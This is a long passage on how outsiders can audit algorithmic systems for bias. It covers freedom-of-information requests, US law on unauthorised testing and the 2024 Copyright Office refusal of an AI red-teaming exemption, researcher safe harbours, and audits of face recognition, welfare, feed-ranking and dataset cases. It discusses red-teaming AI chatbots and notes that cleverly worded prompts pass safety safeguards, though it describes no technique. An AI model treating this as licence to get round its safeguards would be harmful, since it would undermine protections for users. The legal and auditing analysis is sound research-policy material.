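Civio gave too little weight to the security argument. Government software can be old and badly written, and a weakness in it may expose the data of people who had no choice about providing it. But a vague warning doesn't justify keeping the code secret forever. An owner can remove passwords, fix known faults before release, or let an expert read the code on a computer with no internet connection.

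The fear of gaming, which DWP also raised about its fraud model, is a weaker reason to refuse disclosure when applicants cannot change the data the system uses. Nobody can game BOSCO by learning the income limit, because the limit is already public and the program checks incomes against official records. People also cannot change their age or past convictions to improve a score.

### What to ask for and how to narrow it

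Suppose a tenants' group thinks that a city's program for allocating social housing ranks disabled applicants too low. A private supplier wrote the program. The group can learn from the BOSCO case and ask for several things in its first letter, in this order:

1. **The contract and manual.** These show who owns the program, whether the city has the code, and whether it promised the supplier secrecy.
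2. **Counts by group.** The group should ask how many disabled and non-disabled applicants the program ranked, refused or failed to process, and how many got a home. Error messages belong in the count, because BOSCO excluded large families in this way.
3. **The specification and test cases.** Civio obtained these more than six years before it won its case over the code.
4. **The decision rule.** This means the code that ranks applicants, in the version now in use, and the weights if the program learned its rule from data.
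5. **A fallback.** The letter should state which smaller disclosure the group would accept if the city refuses the full one, so that a judge cannot reject it later as a new claim.

The group does not need applicants' names, passwords or the code for the login page, and should say so. It should also ask the city which part each objection covers and what harm release would cause. Spanish law expressly requires public bodies to release the rest of a document when an exception covers only part of it, and many other freedom of information laws have a similar rule.

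The right compromise depends on the city's objection. With BOSCO, offering to take only the decision rule would have addressed much of the security concern, because the rule contains no database connections. The same offer would not satisfy a supplier like Northpointe, for whom the decision rule is the product.

| The owner's objection | What to propose | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
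| Copyright | A copy for this investigation only, with a ban on passing it on | Mistakes that a second team might have found |
| Security | The decision code without passwords or connection details | Faults in how the program fetches data |
| Trade secret | Inspection by an independent expert under a duty of confidence | Anything the contract stops the expert from publishing |
| Gaming | Error rates by group, and the code of a version no longer in use | Faults introduced since that version |
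| Personal data | Tables of counts, with very small groups combined | Harm to the people in those small groups |

A requester who agrees to let the owner remove parts of the code for security should still insist on seeing the instructions that decide when the program looks something up. The owner can leave out the details of how the program connects to databases. BOSCO's fault with large families arose because the program consulted tax records when it did not need to. If the ministry had removed everything to do with databases, Civio might have missed a fault like this in the code.

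If the city will not release any code, the tenants can ask it to run invented applications through the program. They might write 200 pairs of applications, identical except that one applicant in each pair uses a wheelchair, and ask for the rankings. The test would reveal very little of the supplier's method, and the city would find it hard to justify refusing.

Individual applicants in the EU can meanwhile use data protection law to ask for an explanation of an automated decision that affects them, and cite the Dun & Bradstreet ruling if the supplier claims a trade secret. If a dispute reaches court, the tenants' lawyer can propose a protective order or, as an alternative, ask the judge to stop the city from using a program that outsiders cannot check. The city can avoid the problem next time by making the supplier agree to independent inspection before signing the contract, while the supplier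 still wants the sale.

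## Testing a closed system without its owner's permission

If the city refuses to run the tenants' invented applications, the tenants could submit them through its public website. Researchers test commercial systems similarly, by signing up as ordinary users without telling the owner. In the EU, Article 40 gives vetted researchers a legal way to get data from the largest platforms, but the United States has no equivalent. Three kinds of American law may apply to an unauthorised test.

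| Law | What a claimant or prosecutor has to show | What the researcher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service, a contract | The researcher agreed to a term and broke it | Losing the account, and a lawsuit |
| The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The researcher got information from a computer, or a part of one, that was off limits | Prosecution, or a lawsuit if the owner lost enough money, usually at least $5,000 |
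| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | The researcher got past a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work | A lawsuit, with damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. Prosecution requires a wilful breach for profit |

### Invented applicants and the Sandvig case

American law has long accepted offline tests that use false identities. Fair-housing groups send Black and white testers with similar stories to the same landlord. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information about which flats were available, although she never meant to rent one. Online tests use the same method, but websites' terms commonly forbid false profiles, and researchers feared that breaking those terms was a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who obtain information by using a computer "without authorization" or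 by exceeding the authorisation they have.

In 2016 a group of academics and a media company challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked people differently by race or sex. They argued that the First Amendment protects such research.

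In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. Such terms are long, often unread and easy to change, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. Treating a breach as a crime would also let every website owner decide what counts as a crime. Since the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects that research.

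A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but two later developments support it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the CFAA when he looked up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The test is whether the person may enter that part of the computer, whatever their motive. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough to justify a charge. It can withdraw that policy, and the policy does not stop companies from suing.

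Researchers take a greater legal risk when they ignore an owner's direct demand to stop than when they break terms of use that apply to everyone. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the company Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a letter forbidding this.

A company can still sue for breach of contract when the CFAA does not apply. The same appeals court found in 2022 that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the CFAA by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. Later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A university that creates a few dozen test profiles would cause far less loss, but it would still have to pay lawyers to make that argument. Its contract with the platform may also forbid it to publish the results,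 as with the benchmarking bans described earlier.

Websites have good reasons to ban false profiles, since fraudsters use them and fake job applications waste employers' time. A ban that exempted discrimination tests would still address most of these concerns, but companies have little incentive to write one.

### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to stop people from breaking the copy protection on works such as films. The section bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a work, which means decrypting, bypassing, removing or otherwise defeating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure controls access if, in normal operation, a user has to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. A password is the standard example. AI systems come under the section because they run on computer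 programs, which copyright protects.

The ban can block people who want to use a work lawfully, so Congress lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular uses every three years, for three years at a time. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommends exemptions after consulting the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the evidence must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses in the coming three years.

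Fairness researchers already benefit from an exemption that lets scholars at non-profit universities break the copy protection on films and e-books to analyse them in bulk, for example to measure how films portray women. Their university must own the works or hold a permanent licence, and must keep the copies secure. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress widened the exemption so that scholars elsewhere can use these copies for their own research.

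Another exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, such as looking for a flaw that would let thieves into a bank's system. It may not cover checking whether the bank's chatbot gives worse advice to women.

### The exemption that researchers sought in 2024

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to close that gap by letting researchers get past the technical barriers around generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Other supporters wanted a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security researchers, proposed one for good-faith "AI trustworthiness research", defined as testing an AI system for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers would have had to avoid harming anyone and use their findings mainly to make the system more trustworthy. Weiss accepted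 the broader wording.

The supporters listed in NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) included researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, two AI companies, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find flaws in software. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that research into bias could be as valuable for AI as security research has been for computer networks. Senator Mark Warner called it "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" in a letter quoted in Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*.

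Most opponents came from the entertainment industry. They included trade associations for film studios, record companies, video game makers and news publishers, along with the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. An association of app developers also objected. The disc licensors feared that people would use such a broad exemption to unlock disc players and copy films. Opponents also said that nobody had identified which technical barriers blocked the research. They argued that if a company's terms of service forbade the research, section 1201 was not the problem, and researchers could ask the company for permission.

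The Hacking Policy Council had already argued that requiring the owner's permission would reduce the independence, volume and diversity of testing. Owners have chosen lenient auditors in the past, which suggests the council was right.

### Why NTIA backed it

NTIA supported an exemption close to the Hacking Policy Council's text. It judged the research to be fair use on grounds it had already accepted for security research: the purpose is new, the programs are functional, researchers copy only what they need, and a report on a system's bias does not replace the system. Copyright does not protect owners against the damage such a report may do to their reputation.

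The Council's draft covered only equipment that the researcher had lawfully acquired, or computers whose owner or operator had agreed to the testing. NTIA removed this condition because most of the researchers in question were testing systems whose operators had not agreed.

As evidence of harm, NTIA relied mainly on researchers' accounts of their own fears. It cited an open letter, signed by over 350 academics, which said that the risk of suspended accounts and legal reprisals was discouraging independent tests. One paper gave a more concrete example from The New York Times's copyright suit, in which OpenAI had alleged that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

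NTIA did not accept that the obstacle to research is terms of service rather than section 1201. In 2021 the Register had agreed that a security researcher who commits a minor breach of some other law should not face large penalties under section 1201 as a result. NTIA reasoned that a researcher who breaches a user agreement is in a similar position, because section 1201 adds the threat of heavier penalties than the breach itself would bring.

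But NTIA also doubted that section 1201 applied to much of this research. It thought that an account requirement or a limit on how often people can use a system probably isn't the kind of barrier the law protects. It therefore suggested that the Register either say explicitly that the researchers' methods were outside the section or, if she thought they were inside it, recommend the exemption. If she did neither, she could read the existing exemption for security research as covering some of this work.

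### Why the Register refused

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out her reasoning.

She first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT. The supporters had pointed out that most AI systems are not generative and can also be biased, but had given no specific example of section 1201 obstructing research on a non-generative system. She also excluded models that researchers run on their own computers. According to one of the supporters' sources, independent testing concentrates on Meta's open-weight models because nobody can close the researcher's account.

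Perlmutter agreed with the supporters on fair use. She thought it was unclear whether the research involved copying at all, but if it did, she thought all four factors would favour the research. She refused the exemption because she thought something other than section 1201 was stopping the researchers.

First, the company controls the system, so it can suspend an account, limit use, change the model during a study or hide which model it is running. An exemption from section 1201 would prevent none of this. Perlmutter quoted the academics' statement that the "risk of losing account access by itself may dissuade researchers". Facebook had shown in August 2021 how effective cutting off access can be, even without section 1201, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political adverts on the site.

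Her second reason is that the researchers were probably not breaking section 1201 in the first place. She considered three kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Accounts and suspensions | A log-in does control access, but someone who enters valid details has not circumvented it, even if they opened the account in breach of the terms or after a ban |
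| Limits on the rate of use | They make users wait instead of requiring information or a process to get in |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Countless ordinary questions pass through them, so they do not control access, and the system handles a cleverly worded question like any other |

She noted that breaking into an account system would be different and could violate section 1201 and other laws. She also said she was finding only that the researchers' conduct lay outside her authority, not approving of it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, similarly told reporters that the refusal was not a statement about the policy behind the research.

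Perlmutter and NTIA reached different conclusions, but both thought that the section probably did not cover accounts and rate limits. They disagreed about whether researchers' fear of an unclear law counts as harm done by that law. NTIA thought it did. Perlmutter's answer is logically more convincing, because an exemption from a rule that does not apply changes nothing, and a clear statement that the rule does not apply should reduce the fear. But her statement protects researchers less than an exemption would have.

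### Why some advocates called it a partial win

The Hacking Policy Council had asked for such a statement as a second-best outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that researchers who use these common methods may now have grounds to dismiss a threat under section 1201 as bogus. In Cohen, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne's chief legal officer also welcomed the result for reducing the legal risk.

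An exemption would have bound the courts for three years, but judges can disagree with the Register's view of what the section covers. She based her findings on what she called a thin record and on trial court decisions, most but not all of which agree. A company that wants to frighten a researcher could still sue and argue that its system is different.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that decrypting software to test it for bias is probably still illegal, because the relevant exemption covers only security research. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban has probably not circumvented anything under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but could still breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act under the Power Ventures ruling if the company has also sent a letter forbidding further access.

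Even under a full exemption, researchers could have been allowed to unlock a program but not to share the software that did it, so others might have been unable to repeat the audit. Section 1201 separately bans distributing circumvention tools, and the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban.

### The next round of exemptions

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next cycle on 9 June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. On 28 October it sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, names only Class 8, on repair, so readers can't tell from it whether any class covers AI research. Anyone who wants to take part would need to check the full notice soon, because supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March.

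The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, researchers will probably have to wait until 2030 for another decision. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged. The exemption for security research should therefore continue, as Blaze and Bellovin requested in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

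The 2024 decision suggests that a request covering AI built into phones, televisions and other devices might succeed. Perlmutter left such AI out because nobody had submitted evidence about it. Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera and wants to know whether its face recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, but the maker has encrypted the model inside. If the model runs entirely on the camera, neither of her two reasons would apply, because the maker has no account to suspend and the statute expressly counts decryption as circumvention. The researcher would still have to show that copyright protects something behind the encryption, and the program that runs the model would be a safer basis than the weights.

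### Promises not to sue or suspend

The companies that suspend accounts can choose to stop. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, who also worked on the audits of dataset licences described earlier, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* with more than twenty colleagues. The paper proposed that AI developers make two promises.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research into safety or trustworthiness, provided they follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To support her refusal, Perlmutter cited the paper's statement that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions.

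A company could reasonably object that it cannot tell a researcher from someone who wants instructions for a crime, since both may send it the same questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Outside vetting prevents the company from choosing its own auditors, but could exclude journalists and people who don't belong to an institution. An appeal is open to more people but comes only after the suspension has interrupted the study.

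Some companies had already made part of the first promise. The paper reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, had widened its legal safe harbour to include academic research on the safety of its models. But companies usually wrote their policies for security flaws. In its account of the 2024 ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that these policies generally excluded problems such as discrimination.

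HackerOne tried to fill this gap on 20 January 2026 with a standard text that any company can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as giving good-faith testers of AI systems clear authorisation and legal protection. The text protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. Before relying on a company's promise, a researcher should check that it explicitly covers testing for bias or discrimination, and that it protects them from losing their account as well as from being sued.

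A promise not to sue or block testers binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a model's developer may welcome outside testing while the businesses that run the model on their own platforms do not. If a landlord screens tenants with a chatbot built on another company's model, the model developer's promise would not stop the landlord from suing a tester or blocking them from the site.

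## What happened after models, data and code were published

One of the most influential fairness tests of commercial AI used no files from the companies it tested. For Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In 2017 they ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. All three services misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

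### The companies that Gender Shades named

Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates with the companies' names and let other researchers request the photographs, so anyone with access could repeat the test on later versions of the companies' systems. Raji and Buolamwini did this in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

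| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

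The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that being named made a difference. But nobody had measured those two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, and a good score on politicians' portraits does not guarantee a good score on other faces. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a test set it had put together itself, while the outside test gave 17.0%.

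The improvement did not extend to face recognition in general. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 mostly commercial algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

### Two Dutch welfare models

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It scored about 30,000 people a year using 315 details about each, 54 of which were caseworkers' subjective judgements, for example about the person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent more than a hundred freedom of information requests to public bodies across Europe, and Rotterdam gave it far more than most. The city handed over the source code and eventually the model. It also disclosed, apparently by mistake,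 the 12,707 records of past investigations used to train the model. These were in files the city had used to draw charts.

Lighthouse and the magazine *Wired* published their findings in March 2023. The journalists changed one detail about a person at a time, reran the model, and found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise the score. The model combined 500 decision trees, so the effect of each detail depended on the others, and nobody could have worked out these effects from the list of 315 details. They also found that the model was not much better than picking people at random. One likely reason is that the training records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form.

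Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned that it could produce biased results. The journalists therefore explained a harm that had ended before they published their findings. Rotterdam also got worse press than the cities that had refused to share anything, which may discourage other cities from cooperating.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for closer review. It used only 15 details and left out sex, age and nationality. The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city reweighted the training examples to correct this, and the gap narrowed in its tests.

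In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did without finding more that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

In 2025 Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an analysis based on versions of the model and results the city had shared. The reversal may be partly chance, because 1,600 applications contain few wrongly flagged people from any one group. Even so, a developer who published only the corrected test results would have had a convincing fairness report for a model that then failed in practice. The city's decision to run a pilot and act on the result protected applicants. Publication let other cities learn from a failure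 they probably would not have heard about otherwise.

### Twitter's cropping tool

In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the automatic previews of large pictures seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. A model predicted where people would look first and cropped the picture around that point. In May 2021 Twitter published a study that tested the model on pictures combining photographs of two people. Compared with equal treatment, the model favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. Twitter also released the code and the model in a form others could run.

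That summer the company offered prizes of up to $3,500 for finding other harms, in what it called the first bias bounty for an algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, used a face generator to alter portraits step by step until the cropping model gave them higher scores. The changes often made the people look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. A second entry reported that the model tended to crop out people with white hair and people in wheelchairs. A third showed that when pictures contained text in both Latin and Arabic script, the model tended to favour the Latin text when cropping.

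Twitter had tested for bias only by race and sex, so entrants in the bounty quickly added age, weight, disability and language. But each entrant chose what to look for and how to measure it, so the entries are better evidence that a bias exists than of how many users it affected.

Twitter began showing whole pictures on phones before the bounty, because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photographs. Users' complaints and Twitter's own study probably contributed more to that change than the released code did. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off most of the team behind the study and the bounty.

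### The feed code and the feed people see

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chooses posts for users' main feed, now called For You. Readers soon found labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to comments in the code, the company used the labels only to collect metrics and to avoid changes that hurt one group more than others. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that the code should not divide people by party. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, assessing a later release, nevertheless described the earlier code as revealing a preference for Musk's posts. Outsiders could not tell from the published code whether the labels affected ranking, because programs that the company has not released may also use them.

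The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. An analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute warned against concluding that these posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score moves a post up the feed, where more people may react to it, and their reactions change its later scores. Only the company could measure the total effect, by running an experiment.

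Bekavac and Mayer (2026) did the most thorough reading of the code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They examined the version that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2025. It has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the release lacked something they needed, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting.

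One of these gaps is in the ranking formula. A model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or otherwise react to a post. The program then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. All 30 weights in the release are set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. With the published values alone, every post would get the same base score.

The 2025 code can also filter posts using labels from Grok, xAI's language model, including one for spam, but the release contains neither the instructions given to Grok nor a definition of spam. An auditor who suspected that Grok labels posts in African American English as spam more often than similar posts in standard English could not test this from the code alone, because it shows what happens to a labelled post but not which posts get the label. The auditor would need a sample of posts with Grok's labels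 and some information about the people who wrote them.

The release also contained old code that no longer ran. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the newer system does not use, some left over from the old advantages for subscribers. A reader who did not check which code still ran could have reported a bias that X had already removed. The ranking model still takes subscriber status as an input, but the code does not show whether it helps or hurts a post.

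X has published more since then, and each release fills some of the gaps.

| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Code for a new system in which a model based on Grok ranks posts | The trained model, its training data and the weightings |
| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run | The full-size model in use |
| August 2026 | The weightings, more of the filters, and a tool that shows users the labels on their own posts | The full-size model's weights and the instructions given to Grok |

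X said it had left the weightings out of the January release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases give a false impression that outsiders can audit the system. His criticism was fair in January but is less so now. xAI (2026) says the small model added in May has only two layers, so it is useful for learning how the system works but not for measuring the bias of the real one. The August release is a bigger step. Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public* reports that it includes the weightings and is, by X's count, 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release.

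X says the new tool should help people judge whether the system is fair, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. One user's labels are not enough to judge how X treats whole groups. But users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can get the information as a data file, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. Researchers could ask volunteers from different groups to donate their files, then compare how often X restricts each group. Volunteers may not be typical, since people who think X is hiding their posts have more reason to take part.

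Outsiders also need to know that the published code is the code that X runs. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm the match. The August release covers the For You feed, not the whole codebase. Reviewers would have to return regularly, because X can change a setting at any time without publishing anything.

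The strongest evidence of a political effect comes from an experiment on users. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a study by Gauthier and colleagues that assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one. People given the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, and that feed showed more conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. The researchers did not need the code for this experiment, but they could not identify which part of the system was responsible. Researchers could look for the cause if they had the full model and its settings.

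### How much checking takes place

Few auditors read source code, partly because they can seldom get it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one of the audits, a study of news apps, inspected source code directly.

Outsiders can test a model with free software that calculates fairness measures, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 or Microsoft's Fairlearn, but much of this software is no longer maintained. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, counted 62 such projects on GitHub and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 (32%). Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, report the same share as of 2024 and count a project as active if someone had changed it within the past year.

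A project without recent changes may still work, since the formula for a false positive rate stays the same. But an old tool may no longer run if the software it depends on has changed, and it may not be able to handle a language model. The list of 62 projects is also incomplete, because the researchers took only the top ten results for each search term.

Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, found that 53% of open-source fairness tool projects became inactive within three years. Projects backed by companies or other non-academic organisations were the most stable, and active projects had more contributors. A university team may lose its programmer when a grant or a doctorate ends. As a result, auditors often rely on tools maintained by the companies whose models they want to test. This is less worrying than relying on a company's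 own audit, because anyone can inspect the tools' code.

Nobody seems to have counted how many published models outsiders have tested for fairness. The share is probably very small, since Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Reuel and colleagues found that independent evaluators concentrate on a few famous developers. Many of the hosted models are copies or slight modifications that hardly anyone uses, so the share matters less than whether anyone has tested the models used to make decisions about people, and outsiders often cannot download those.

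### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Outside checks have sometimes led creators to withdraw published datasets. Tiny Images contained about 80 million small pictures labelled with nouns. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. The creators took the dataset down that year, explained why, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

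Prabhu and Birhane had asked for less than this. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), their audit recommended removing the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do after finding potentially offensive labels on 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people. The creators of Tiny Images said the pictures were too many and too small to check by hand. Researchers still use CIFAR-10, a popular test set drawn from Tiny Images. Its ten categories are all animals or vehicles.

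Two other datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, went offline with less explanation in the spring of 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* had drawn attention to them. For MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft had collected about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people from the web without asking them. DukeMTMC consisted of video recorded in 2014 by eight cameras on the campus of Duke University, and its creators had not obtained the consent of the people filmed.

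To study what happened after the datasets were published, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read a sample of about one in five of the papers that cited each dataset or something built from it (*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, 2021).

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample that used the data in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Rough total for 2020, if the sample is typical | 275 | 370 |
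| Original still available elsewhere | Yes | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| What the old website showed | Filler text | An error message |
| Reason given | "The research challenge is over" | An apology for breaking research ethics rules, not on the dataset's own page |

Most of these researchers used derived versions, such as a cleaned set of faces or pictures cut from the video. Some may not have known about the withdrawal. Neither website said to stop using the data, and Microsoft's explanation suggested that nothing was wrong.

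Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub that offered models trained on the photographs in MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the dataset was withdrawn. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 projects had released their models under licences that allow commercial use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. The number may be lower partly because the later study used a different search method, a web search for the dataset's name.

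Withdrawal probably prevented some harm. Newcomers can no longer download the face images from Microsoft, and careful researchers who hear about the problem will choose another dataset. The people pictured are better off with fewer copies in circulation, even if some remain.

But withdrawing a dataset also removes evidence, as happened with Books3. Suppose a police force uses a face-matching program built on one of the models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and the program makes more mistakes with South Asian women. An auditor would want to know how many South Asian women were among the celebrities and whether their photographs were correctly labelled. Without lawful access to the dataset, the auditor can measure the error but cannot trace it to the data, and the developer can keep selling the program.

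### The removal and reissue of LAION-5B

The same conflict arose with the image datasets published by LAION, the non-profit that won the Hamburg copyright case. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the earlier LAION-400M, reported pornography, misogyny and racist stereotypes in the data. The paper argued against withdrawing the dataset, because researchers could seldom examine data of this kind, and proposed a stricter licence instead.

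In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the larger LAION-5B contained 3,226 entries they suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Viewing the images would have been illegal, so they used automated scores to pick out suspicious links and compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse material, with help from a Canadian child protection centre. LAION took both datasets offline.

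The links had to be removed immediately, whatever their value to fairness audits, because each copy of the list could lead people to the images, and each download of the images harmed the children again. But Stanford could find the links only because LAION had published them. Companies that collect images from the web in private may have the same material, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

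In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child protection organisations, including 1,008 links from the Stanford report. People who already had the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that had been removed, without LAION having to publish a list of illegal links. A second version also left out most other sexual content.

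For eight months, researchers had no official copy of the data to study, although developers had trained widely used image generators on it. The cleaned version is adequate for many fairness questions, such as which jobs the captions associate with women. But it has about 5.5 billion entries, compared with 5.85 billion in the original, and the known abuse links account for only a tiny part of that difference. An auditor explaining the behaviour of an older model should therefore not assume that the two versions are otherwise identical.

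### How to withdraw a dataset

The creators of a dataset can reduce the harm and still leave auditors something to work with. A sound withdrawal has four steps:

1. **Post a notice.** The dataset's web page should stay at the same address and state the date of withdrawal. It should say whether people must also stop using derived datasets and trained models. The creators should send the notice to websites that host copies and to the makers of derived versions, since most users never visit the original page.
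2. **Keep a record of versions.** This should include a permanent identifier and fingerprint for each version, the licence, the documentation, and the log of removals by group that any maintained dataset needs. An auditor can then tell which version a model was trained on.
3. **Give the reason.** A wrong label, a missing consent form and an illegal image call for different responses from users. "The research challenge is over" helps with none of them.
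4. **Keep a controlled archive.** An independent body, such as a university library, can store the original and let approved auditors analyse it in a secure research environment. They should be able to study existing models but not train new ones for other purposes.

The fourth step has legal and moral limits. Research archives should not keep images of child abuse, which only bodies with legal authority should hold. Someone who never agreed to appear in DukeMTMC may want the video destroyed rather than locked away. EU data protection law lets researchers and public archives refuse some requests for erasure if deletion would seriously impair their work, but they need safeguards and a good reason to keep each kind of data. Where they must delete the originals, they can keep counts by group and the results of earlier tests, as long as these do not identify anyone.

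For face datasets, the archive should first find out whether models trained on the data are still in use. If they are, the need to examine those models is a strong reason to keep the data for a fixed period. If they are not, the people in the photographs have a stronger case for having the data deleted. The archive can review the decision every few years. The dataset's creators should not decide alone, because they may want an embarrassing dataset to disappear.

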